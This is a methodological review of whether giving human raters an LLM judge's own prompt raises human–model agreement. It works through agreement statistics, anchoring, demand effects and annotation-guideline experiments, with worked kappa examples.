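# Does giving human raters the model's instructions make them grade like the model?

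## The question and how agreement between raters is measured

Many researchers who build language models now use another language model to grade what their models write. To show that this grader can be trusted, they ask people to grade a sample of the same material and report how often the people and the model agree. They can give these people guidelines written for human readers or the same instructions the model gets. Using the model's instructions may change how people grade, and therefore what their agreement with the model shows.

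A team at the London company Relation Therapeutics gave two biologists the exact prompt that OpenAI's GPT-4o had received as a grader (Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Tiny Moves*, describes a system that repairs written accounts of biological pathways, the chains of reactions through which a cell does its work, after the team has planted errors in them. GPT-4o reads each repaired pathway and decides whether the planted error is still there. To check those decisions, the team asked the biologists to judge 20 repaired pathways without seeing the model's labels or each other's. One biologist gave the same label as the model on all 20. The other's agreement with the model was 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, a score on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. With 20 yes-or-no items, this means that the biologist and the model differed on one.

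The result may show that GPT-4o is good at spotting leftover errors. But the 20 items may also have been so easy that any careful biologist would label them the same way under any instructions. Or the prompt may have specified in advance how to treat doubtful cases, so that all the raters applied the same rule and nobody checked it. The team itself calls the exercise a sanity check.

Agreement was lower in a second test, in which the raters again used the model's own prompt to judge whether 27 reaction steps from known pathways appeared correctly in a reconstructed account. Alpha was 0.35 to 0.70 between a person and the model, depending on the criterion, and 0.63 to 0.93 between the two people. Part of the gap came from reactions that the reference database describes in terms of a whole family of molecules. When the reconstruction named one member of the family, GPT-4o marked it wrong, while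 the biologists accepted it as a fair representative. The prompt required specific reference to each molecule, but the biologists and the model applied that requirement differently.

The alphas measure human–human agreement and human–model agreement, but not correctness. Shared instructions could raise any one of these three without changing the others.

### Human raters, LLM judges and what they read

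*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) defines human evaluation as evaluation by people following a given guideline, so instructions are part of the method. An LLM judge, which some authors call an autorater, is a large language model that receives a prompt and returns a score, a label or a preference between two answers. "Rater" covers both people and models.

Yang and colleagues reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from four computational linguistics conferences. Under 1% of papers before 2023 used LLM judges, compared with 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked an LLM judge against people, so the checks that do exist matter a great deal.

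In early work, researchers gave models instructions written for people. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, took instructions that earlier studies had written for human raters and gave them, with the same stories and questions, to several language models and three English teachers. The Relation Therapeutics team did the reverse, giving human raters the model's instructions. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, instead wrote one text for both from the outset. They worked in political science, where the instructions for labelling texts are called a codebook. Their template has seven components, drawn from the literature on prompting models: a role, a definition of the topic, a description of the study and its data, a definition of the category, classification rules, the wording of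 the labels, and directions to reason step by step. Three doctoral students and 13 models then worked from identical codebooks.

Six parts are enough for comparing studies. The prompt that GPT-4o and the biologists shared in the first pathway test contains all six.

| Part of the instructions | What it covers | Instance in the prompt from Dobrowolska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The task and the material | Pairs of correct and corrupted statements, with a candidate pathway to check |
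| Criteria | What earns each label or score | The error persists if it appears in the candidate pathway |
| Response options | The permitted answers | 1 or 0 |
| Worked examples | Sample items with the judgment explained | "A phosphorylates B" becomes "A phosphorylates C"; the error is C |
| Role | Whom the rater should act as | An evaluator of biological pathways |
| Reasoning directions | Steps on the way to an answer | Copy out the relevant fragment, then give the score |

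A rubric states the criteria and describes what performance at each score looks like. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from education research. Criteria are often less specific than their writers suppose. Chiang and Lee asked how grammatically correct a story was without saying what counts as grammar, and one teacher rejected ChatGPT's rating because the model had counted punctuation mistakes.

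The other parts matter too, including some that look like formalities. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences on four numerical scales and compared the results with human ratings from 1 to 7. The models rated toxicity too high on a scale from −3 to 3, by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to the seven-point scale. They think this is probably because zero reads as "neutral" and not as the midpoint. The effect shrank when a longer prompt defined each score. The role assigned to a model can also fail to match the human raters. Huynh and colleagues point out that researchers have prompted models to score student essays as an "English teacher", although the guidelines for some of those essays said that the human raters should not be teachers.

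Some prompts also contain a rule for doubtful cases. The judge prompt in *Asking Back* (2026), a study of hidden markers in model output, allows the answers "yes", "no" and "abstain" and instructs the model to answer "no" when uncertain. Human raters given the same rule will also tend to answer "no" in doubtful cases, which can raise agreement whether or not "no" is correct.

Sharing the instructions is different from showing people the model's answers. In the validation for *RobustMAD* (2026), which tests models that help to detect anomalies, five experts received the correct answer, the candidate answer, and the LLM judge's score and explanation, then marked whether they agreed with the score. Seeing the score first may make experts more likely to agree with it, which psychologists call anchoring. The biologists at Relation Therapeutics knew the model's rules but did not see its verdicts.

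A study can give raters the model's instructions with or without showing them its labels. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators received directions that matched the model's simple prompt and reviewed 40 text fragments with the model's labels in view. Agreement between the annotators and agreement with the model were both between 70% and 80%. When the researchers removed the labels, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they went back to showing them. Showing the labels was a sensible way to save time, but it made agreement on the remaining 160 fragments weaker evidence about the model than blind agreement would have been. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) makes the same comparison on a larger scale, using one codebook for annotators who saw a model's suggested labels and annotators who saw none.

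### Scores for agreement

The simplest score is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Its well-known weakness is that when nearly all items deserve a "pass", two raters can agree most of the time even if they assign passes almost at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain the correction with coins. Imagine that each rater labels every item by tossing an unfair coin, weighted so that it comes up "pass" as often as that rater really gave passes. The two coins will match on some share of the items, and this share is the expected agreement. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond that level, divided by the most that the raters could have achieved beyond it:

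κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Take two raters who each judge 100 answers.

| | Rater 2 passes | Rater 2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater 1 fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two raters both pass 70 of the 100 answers and both fail 10, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater passes 80% of the answers. If they graded independently and at random at that rate, they would both pass an answer with probability 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 and both fail it with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, so expected agreement is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

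Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. These raters disagree on 20% of the answers, where chance would produce 32%, so they have removed only a little over a third of the disagreement expected by chance. Each rater fails 20 answers, but the other fails only 10 of those, so agreement is 0.50 on fails, compared with 0.875 on passes. For a judge meant to catch bad answers, the 0.50 is more useful than the overall agreement of 80%, which obscures it.

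If the raters instead agree on 40 passes and 40 fails and still disagree on 20 answers, half in each direction, percent agreement remains 0.80, but expected agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.60. The same effect appears in real data. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, where few texts deserved the positive label, the three human coders agreed on 90% of pairwise comparisons but had an alpha of only 0.37. This matters for any study of instructions because a stricter rubric makes raters fail more answers, which by itself shifts expected agreement. A kappa reported without the raw agreement and the label frequencies is hard to interpret. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which uses an LLM judge to label harmful patterns in model responses, reports at least the kappa and the raw agreement: 86.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.71 between people and the judge, and 88.9% and 0.76 among people.

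Krippendorff's alpha extends the correction for chance to any number of raters, missing ratings, and graded scales as well as simple labels. Kendall's tau compares the order in which two raters rank the items, so a model that scores every essay one point below a human rater can still have a perfect tau with that rater. Huynh and colleagues chose tau for this reason, since models often use a narrower range of scores than people do, or score consistently higher or lower. In Chiang and Lee's study, text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, tended to score higher than the teachers. Its tau with them was 0.38 to 0.43 for a story's relevance to its prompt, but only 0.12 to 0.14 for grammaticality. They suspect that relevance is easy to check, whereas the instructions didn't define grammaticality.

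None of these formulas uses an answer key. If someone later established that 30 of the 70 answers both raters passed in the worked example were wrong, kappa would still be 0.375. Methodologists distinguish reliability, which is whether raters reproduce one another's judgments, from validity, which is whether those judgments measure the intended quality, or construct. Nakamura and colleagues observe that the two can conflict. A rule to count a keyword's occurrences, for example, is easy for anyone to replicate but usually captures the concept badly.

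Disagreement is just as ambiguous. When a model's label differs from a person's, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the rule may support both readings. Nakamura and colleagues note that we cannot distinguish these cases by comparing the model with human labels alone.

### The experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would randomly assign people to either ordinary guidelines or the model's usual prompt, and would also run the model under two texts. Giving the model the same two texts is most informative, because people and the model then share instructions in two of the four combinations and have different instructions in the other two.

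| | Model works from its own prompt | Model works from the ordinary guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| People work from the ordinary guidelines | Different texts | Shared text |
| People work from the model's prompt | Shared text | Different texts |

People and the model can each be given either the model's prompt or the ordinary guidelines, which makes four combinations. Most validation studies test only one, but testing all four helps distinguish the possible explanations for higher agreement. To use invented numbers, if human–model kappa is 0.60 in the two combinations where people and the model have the same text and 0.45 in the other two, the match between the texts produces the extra agreement. If kappa is instead 0.60 whenever people have the model's prompt and 0.45 whenever they have the ordinary guidelines, regardless of which text the model has, the match contributes nothing, and the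 model's prompt is probably just a clearer set of instructions for people.

The experiment needs to vary the model's prompt because models can react to wording that people might ignore. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging a prompt's clauses without changing its meaning shifted a model's labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. If researchers tested only one model prompt, they could mistake an effect of its particular wording for an effect of giving raters the same instructions as the model.

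Each cell needs a measure of human–model agreement, and each group of people needs a measure of human–human agreement. If giving people the model's prompt raises both by the same amount, they have come to agree more with each other as well as with the model. If it raises human–model agreement much more, they have moved towards the model in particular. Each group must consist of different people, because raters can't disregard a rubric they have already read, and no rater should see the model's labels.

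The experiment also needs an independent standard for measuring accuracy, which is the hardest part to supply. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's second task, the standard depended partly on the judges' own verdicts. The judges decided whether answers to difficult exam questions were correct, with the official solution in front of them. When at least 90% of the 60 judge set-ups agreed about an answer, the majority verdict became the true label, and this settled 553 of the 600 answers. An error that nearly all the judges shared would therefore have counted as correct. Constructs such as essay quality have no answer key, and the nearest substitute is probably a panel of experts who have read neither set of instructions.

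Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, came fairly close to this design. They gave people and four models identical items, each with two sentences, and varied the text around them. Some items came with an instruction to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first, some with an instruction to do an unrelated task such as judging sentiment, and others with an irrelevant remark or no instruction. Each person answered one test item, followed by a few control items. When the instruction was for an unrelated task, people mostly did that task, while every model except GPT-4 tended to go on judging whether the second sentence followed. So people and models could do different tasks when given the same text. But the study scored both against known labels and did not measure their agreement with each other. Its items were also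 deliberately easy, unlike the borderline cases where a rubric matters most.

Most other studies include only one part of the design. Each one rewrites the people's instructions, rewrites the model's, gives both the same text, or varies whether people see the model's answers. The sections below cover these parts, starting with the reasons to expect that shared instructions would make people judge like a model.

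## Why shared instructions might make people judge like a model

A biologist who works from GPT-4o's prompt could agree with GPT-4o for four reasons. The prompt may define a leftover error more exactly than the biologist would alone (specification). If it contains examples with scores, the biologist may give scores closer to those (anchoring). It may allow only a 1 or a 0, which hides differences that a longer scale would show (restricted options). Or the biologist may guess which answer the researchers expect or the model would give, and supply it (demand). A different change to the instructions would remove each effect, so an experimenter can tell them apart.

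### Specification

If ten people grade essays for "quality", some will reward the argument and others will mark down the spelling. An instruction to ignore spelling removes that disagreement among everyone who follows it, whether person or model. If specification is the explanation, people given the model's instructions should agree more with each other as well as with the model. A paraphrase of the model's prompt should also work as well as the original, as long as it sets the same criteria.

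*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports roughly this pattern after one of its codebooks was revised to add clearer definitions, explicit rules for inclusion and exclusion, and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached agreement of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the revised codebook, perhaps because it was too complex for them to apply consistently.

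Raters can follow bad criteria as faithfully as good ones. In *RubricBench* (2026), annotators used a rubric to choose the better of two answers. They chose correctly 92.0% of the time with human-written rubrics but only 61.0% with rubrics that Google's Gemini generated. Guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy alone can't show whether the annotators made the same mistakes as each other, or as a model with the same rubric. If specification is at work, their mistakes should match, and agreement could be high even though the judgments are poor.

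### Anchoring

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that received 10 and 45 in the group that received 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

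An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 through 8, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw the numbers in descending order (8 × 7 × 6 and so on) and 512 among those who saw them in ascending order. Some grading prompts tell the rater to settle on a provisional score before giving a final one, and the provisional score could also act as an anchor.

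Psychologists still disagree about why anchoring happens. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor, adjust towards a plausible answer and stop too soon. If so, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no effect of time pressure. In one study, participants' estimates of river lengths averaged 1,567 km more with high anchors than with low ones, and the gap was about as large without a time limit as with one. Röseler and colleagues would discard the theory's present version, but they think a version in which people adjust back and forth could survive.

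Strack and Mussweiler proposed a rival account, selective accessibility, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997). They argued that comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, and that these facts then shape the estimate. *Anchoring Revisited* gives the example of asking whether Germany's mean temperature is above or below 20°C. Someone who considers whether it might be 20°C may recall hot summers more readily than cold winters, and so guess too high. The account was widely accepted for years, but in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (2019), Harris, Blower and colleagues could not reproduce one of its main findings.

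On the scale distortion view, anchors change how people use numbers, not what they believe about the thing they are judging. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* gives the standard example. Estimating a raccoon's weight in pounds affects people's later estimate of a giraffe's weight in pounds, but rating the raccoon's weight on a seven-point scale does not. On this view, people picture the same giraffe but attach a different number to it. *Anchoring without scale distortion* provides some of the evidence against this view. Anchors still affected estimates after people answered twelve intervening questions about other values on the same scale. The value people considered just before the estimate made little difference, although it should have distorted the scale most.

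If scored examples only change how raters use the scoring scale, everyone's scores may shift while the order of the essays stays the same. Agreement with the model, as measured by kappa or alpha, could then rise without any change in Kendall's tau. If the examples change what raters notice in an essay, the order could change too.

The anchoring effect is better established than its explanations. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remains large after corrections for publication bias. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, measured something else or merely happened to be nearby. Incentives also appeared to weaken it, but they did not in a new preregistered study of 1,968 people included in an earlier version of the analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*. Knowledge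 of the subject weakened anchoring in both the earlier analysis and the new study.

Expertise gives only modest protection against anchoring, at least in law. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 29 studies, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues compared legal professionals, including law students, with lay people. In studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, the average effect was 0.49 standard deviations for professionals and 0.64 for lay people. In studies that compared high anchors with low ones, it was 0.84 and 0.94. Neither difference was statistically significant. Correcting for publication bias cut the overall effects by about a third, from 0.58 to 0.40 in the first kind of study and from 0.91 to 0.62 in the second. Anchoring also occurred on scales with fixed limits, which nearly all grading scales have.

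### When an instruction text can act as an anchor

A worked example in which an essay gets 4 out of 6 has the main features of a classic anchor, because the number is on the same scale as the rater's answer and the rater has to think about it. A bare definition, such as "an essay is coherent if each paragraph follows from the one before", can specify what is being rated but contains no score to anchor the rating. A list describing every score from 1 to 6 is closer to the definition, since it includes all the possible answers and favours none of them.

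Stray numbers elsewhere in a prompt, such as the count of essays in the batch, are unlikely to affect ratings much. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a post on a blog about replication, argues that numbers unrelated to the question have little or no effect. But *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, a survey of researchers, found that both citation counts and arbitrary access codes influenced ratings of papers the respondents had cited. It also acknowledges that attending to citations may improve the ratings. A well-chosen example, which is meant to influence the rater, could improve them too.

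Worked examples also differ from the wheel of fortune because the score belongs to a different item. Strack and Mussweiler found that judgments could move away from an anchor when the two things compared were different enough. A brilliant essay with a score of 6 might therefore make an average essay look worse and lower its score. Anchoring may also be weaker when the answer is a label. In the two studies where Röseler and colleagues had people mark a visual scale or choose between two options instead of typing a number, the anchoring effect largely disappeared.

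A researcher could test for anchoring by keeping every definition and replacing the examples with others that have higher or lower scores, all correct under the rubric. If the examples anchor people, their ratings of the remaining items should shift. Human–model agreement would rise only if the examples moved people towards the model's scores, which might not happen if the model reacts to the examples differently. Anchoring is more direct when people see the model's score for the item they are judging, which a later section covers.

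### Restricted options

Suppose a model labels 100 answers "yes" or "no", while a person may also choose "unclear". The numbers here are invented.

| Person's label | Model says "yes" | Model says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35 | 5 |
| No | 5 | 35 |
| Unclear | 10 | 10 |

The two raters agree on 70 of the 100 answers. Chance would produce agreement of 0.40, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50. If the "unclear" option is removed and the person tosses a coin for those 20 answers, about 10 of the guesses will match the model's labels. Observed agreement rises to 0.80, expected agreement to 0.50 and kappa to 0.60. Kappa rises even though it corrects for chance and neither rater's judgment of any answer has changed.

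Merging the points of a scale can have the same effect. If the pass mark is 4 out of 7, a person who would give an answer 5 and a model that would give it 6 both record a pass. But if one would give it 3 and the other 4, a one-point difference becomes complete disagreement, so the effect depends on where the scores fall relative to the pass mark.

Removing answer options should raise agreement between any two raters whose disagreements involved those options, even if neither has read the criteria closely. Restoring the options or asking for written reasons would reveal the disagreement again. If the instructions instead raise agreement by specifying the criteria, the raters' reasons should also become more alike.

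Sharing a set of labels can explain high agreement in a study with two labels. It is less likely to explain why the model's prompt produces more agreement than ordinary guidelines, because researchers usually give people and models the same labels anyway so that they can compare the answers directly.

### Demand

Demand characteristics are cues that let participants in a study infer its hypothesis and that may change their behaviour. Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2025) warn that researchers often leave them uncontrolled in studies involving computers, partly because a computerised procedure seems immune to the experimenter's influence. A model's prompt can contain many such cues. For instance, if it addresses the reader as an AI judge, people may try to answer as they imagine a machine would, perhaps more literally than usual. This would bring their judgements closer to the model's only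 if they correctly imagine how it would answer.

Demand effects depend on what raters believe about the instructions, so researchers can test for them by giving two groups identical instructions and telling only one group that an AI judge uses them. Specification, anchoring and restricted options would not produce a difference between the groups.

The size of such effects varies widely. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effect sizes from 52 studies that manipulated these cues. On average, participants' responses shifted 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis. But individual effects were expected to range from 0.89 standard deviations towards it to 0.46 away from it, so some participants may resist what they think the researcher wants.

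Paid online participants may hardly react to learning a study's hypothesis. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025, *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 2,254 people on the recruitment site Prolific. The tasks were a game about sharing money, a moral dilemma and an exercise meant to change attitudes to a group. Learning the hypothesis changed what participants believed about the study but not how they responded. Experimenter demand is therefore a weak explanation for agreement among crowd workers, but it is harder to dismiss when the raters are the researchers themselves, who know which result would help their paper.

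### When people and models read the same words differently

Researchers who score text using an LLM judge's own instructions can still disagree with it systematically. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a study of methods for steering what language models write, the authors used the judge's instructions to score 1,200 passages from 0 to 2 on several criteria. They differed from the judge by one point about twice as often on instruction following as on the other criteria. In many of these cases, the response was like one that answered the prompt "Explain a belief" by explaining what a belief is. The judge accepted such responses as relevant, but the authors thought the responses failed to follow the instruction, presumably because the authors expected an account of a particular belief. After this mismatch was taken into account, agreement on instruction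 following was close to agreement on the other criteria.

When people and a model read a criterion differently, their disagreements cluster around that criterion and mostly run the same way, whereas careless mistakes would tend to fall in both directions and across all the criteria. For example, the biologists accepted one molecule as a representative of its family and GPT-4o did not. Once someone notices such a difference, adding a sentence to the instructions might settle it.

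People may also follow a model's prompt more faithfully than the model does. In *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, reviewers who used the model's final prompt agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.75 on the total score. Reviewers in an earlier study had reached only 0.32 with the criteria the prompt was developed from, although comparing separate studies can't show how much of the gain came from the prompt. The models' scores correlated with human judgments at 0.77 for preservation of meaning but only 0.28 for simplicity. The models sometimes scored the same text differently on a second attempt, misread the German, or failed to penalise invented content as the instructions required.

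So shared instructions can make people agree more with one another without making them agree more with the model. Models can also agree on an interpretation that people don't share, which is why *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) distinguishes consensus among LLM judges from agreement with people. In its human data, three people rated answers about health, finance and everyday matters for task quality, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (invented content), and their ratings correlated with one another at only 0.30 to 0.45. The models came closest to the average human rating on task quality, which was also where the people agreed most with each other. When people interpret the same wording of a criterion differently, there is no single human interpretation for the model to match.

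## Experiments that change only the human raters' instructions

People who label the same texts can agree closely or hardly at all, depending on their instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly assigned 60 crowdworkers in the UK to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. Only the instructions differed between groups. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

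| Group | Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Disregard what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Disregard your own feelings; consult the full written criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it | 72.5% | 0.15 |

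Raw agreement rose along with kappa, so the correction for chance did not create the difference.

The third group, who had the short definition, were asked about criteria but agreed no more than the people who gave personal opinions. The same posts also tended to divide both groups. These results are evidence against the simpler explanation that people agree more just because they are asked about criteria instead of their feelings. Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with little guidance fall back on their own views.

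In the prompts that the paper prints, only the group with detailed guidelines was asked to judge objectively, so that request may explain some of the gap. It probably doesn't explain much, since telling people to ignore their feelings gives them nothing to apply instead. The team used only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, and put equal numbers of men and women in each group because they expected men and women to disagree. People often agree about clear cases with minimal guidance, so there would have been less disagreement for the guidelines to remove in a random sample of posts.

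### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

Röttger and colleagues ran the experiment to illustrate the difference between two kinds of annotation. In descriptive annotation, researchers want each rater's own view, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they want every rater to apply a single view set out in the guidelines. A sociologist studying beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive annotation, while an engineer building a filter to enforce a platform's policy needs prescriptive annotation.

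When researchers ask raters for personal views, a low kappa may simply reflect a range of opinion and is no reason to think the data are bad. When they ask raters to apply a policy, a low kappa means that some raters misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. Rewriting the guidelines does not always help. *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, a 2026 paper on diagnosing subjective labelling tasks, distinguishes vague boundaries between categories, which tighter guidance can often fix, from categories that overlap so much that raters keep finding both in the same text. Researchers have to redesign overlapping categories or accept several perspectives.

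An LLM judge's prompt is usually prescriptive, because someone has decided what should count and written it down. People who work from a detailed prompt are therefore much like the group with detailed guidelines, and they should agree more with one another than people who follow their own views. But they will be agreeing on the prompt writer's interpretation. Röttger and colleagues' experiment had no model and no answer key, so its kappa of 0.78 measures only agreement among humans. Equally detailed guidelines that exempted insults made in jest might have produced just as much agreement on different labels.

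Röttger and colleagues think it helps to write the chosen view down, because other people can then read it and object to it. They also accept that no guidelines cover every case. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of them in 2021, and raters still have to use their own judgment when the guidelines don't cover a case.

### When a definition or a longer text changes little

*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a short definition makes raters agree more. Six of the researchers first labelled German tweets about refugees and reached an alpha of only 0.38, although they knew the published definitions of hate speech. The researchers then randomly assigned 56 internet users to judge 20 of these tweets, either with Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above each one or with no definition. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the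 definition did not consistently raise it. The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it found no increase close to the one that detailed guidelines later produced.

The definition did change people's answers. Those who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% among those who did not. They also gave the same answer to whether a tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it in all but 18 of 500 cases, as if they were applying the definition to both questions. So a definition can shift a group's average answer without making its members agree more. If a model recommended banning a third of the tweets, people with the definition would match its overall rate much better than people without it.

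Adding more text may not help either. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), 864 people marked the surgical instruments in images from keyhole operations. Each person worked from one of three sets of slides: a 168-word text, a 446-word text with counterexamples and unusual cases, or a 961-word version with pictures. People given the 446-word text did not do significantly better than those given the shortest one, although professional annotators had said in a survey that comprehensive descriptions improve their work. With pictures, the odds of missing an instrument completely were 0.37 times those with the shortest text, and most of the improvement was on difficult images.

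The pictures may not account for all of the improvement, because the version with pictures also had more than twice as many words as the next longest. The groups also worked one after another, at least ten days apart, and people were not randomly assigned to them. The choice of annotators made a larger difference than the choice of slides. A professional's odds of missing an instrument were 0.09 times a crowdworker's. All these figures measure accuracy rather than agreement, because they compare people's markings with reference markings.

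Leaving gaps in a rule may remove much of its benefit. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) compares complete rules, incomplete rules and general standards in an image-labelling task, and concludes that clear rules and higher pay improve performance. Among annotators given complete rules, 56% felt that the instructions had helped a lot, compared with 40% of those given incomplete rules and 43% of those given standards. These are only impressions, but annotators evidently found incomplete rules about as helpful as general standards.

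A list of facts to check against may help raters more than further explanation. Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022), in *Consultation Checklists*, had a clinician listen to 20 medical consultations and list every fact discussed in each. Three other clinicians then used the lists to judge computer-generated notes of the same consultations. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.969 on the number of listed facts that a note covered or left out, and 0.726 on the number of correct and incorrect statements in it. In an earlier study, where clinicians worked from the recordings, the figures were 0.374 and 0.541.

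Savkov and colleagues warn that the two studies are not directly comparable because the studies used different data and different numbers of raters. Their clinicians had also done two practice tasks and discussed every disagreement before starting. Alpha was only 0.522 when the clinicians had to decide how important each statement was, which required more judgment.

A checklist of this kind is closer to an answer key than to a rubric, so all the raters who use it can repeat its omissions. In a pilot, two clinicians listed the facts from the same ten consultations, and about 22% of the facts on one clinician's lists were missing from the other's. If a checklist leaves out a symptom that the patient mentioned, all three raters may agree perfectly in marking a note wrong for including it, even though the note is right.

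### The same criteria with a different question

Two groups can also read the same criteria and judge differently because only one knows that the criteria are part of a rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and a set of guidelines for online comments. Each prohibited three features. For example, a dog broke the pet code if it was large, was poorly groomed or looked aggressive. Some crowdworkers looked at a picture of a dog and answered yes or no for each feature, without being told about the code. The researchers counted a violation if someone answered yes at least once. Other crowdworkers read the code, decided whether the dog broke it, and then marked which features justified their decision. For each code, 20 people in each condition labelled each of 2,000 items.

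People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. People who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. In the meal task, the two procedures produced significantly different labels for 38% of all the pictures and for 63% of the contentious ones.

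Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether people who saw the rule answered differently because they knew more about the situation. A further group answered the questions about features after learning, for instance, that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces, and their answers still differed from those of people who judged the rule. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, nor did asking for the reasons before the verdict. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone, which fits the results but remains a hypothesis. They recruited people for one condition after another, in batches, so assignment was not strictly random, but the difference remained after they adjusted for the demographic information they had.

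The finding matters for LLM judges that answer a list of yes-or-no checks before reaching a verdict. A person who reads the same checks but gives only an overall verdict may be more lenient than the checks imply, even if the person and the model understand every criterion the same way. To share instructions fully, researchers have to give people the framing and the order of the questions as well as the criteria.

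Balagopalan and colleagues also qualify the hate speech result, pointing out that neither of the approaches Röttger and colleagues describe has raters directly judge whether posts violate a content policy. Moderators who had the same detailed guidelines and knew their answers would get posts removed might agree just as closely while labelling fewer posts as hateful.

Information about the texts can also change raters' judgments. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), a review of how researchers treat disagreement among annotators, describes one study in which people judged possible hate speech differently once they knew the author's probable race or variety of English. In a validation study, human raters and the model have different information if only the raters can see where a text came from, even when their rubrics are identical.

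### Examples that people copy

People can pick up habits that the examples in their instructions were not meant to teach. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 tests of language understanding for which researchers had paid crowdworkers to write the items, mostly questions. The crowdworkers' instructions included a few sample items. For each test, the team looked for recurring phrases of two or more words in the samples, merged close variants such as "how long did" and "how long was", and took the most frequent as the dominant pattern. They then searched for that pattern in the crowdworkers' own items.

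On average, the dominant pattern appeared in 73% of the sample items and 61% of the crowdworkers' items. In a test about the duration of events, all three sample questions used "how long", and so did 88% of the crowdworkers' questions. Sometimes the crowdworkers exaggerated the pattern. In Quoref, a reading test, they asked for the name of a person or thing in nearly 60% of their questions, compared with 36% of the sample questions.

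Parmar and colleagues doubt that the results can be explained by "how long" being the natural way to ask about duration, because tests of similar skills had different dominant patterns, each matching its own samples. They also had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks with and without the samples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with samples and 38% of those written without. For questions about names, the shares were 32% and 8%. With only ten participants, these figures are rough, and the 38% suggests that the task itself accounts for part of the pattern.

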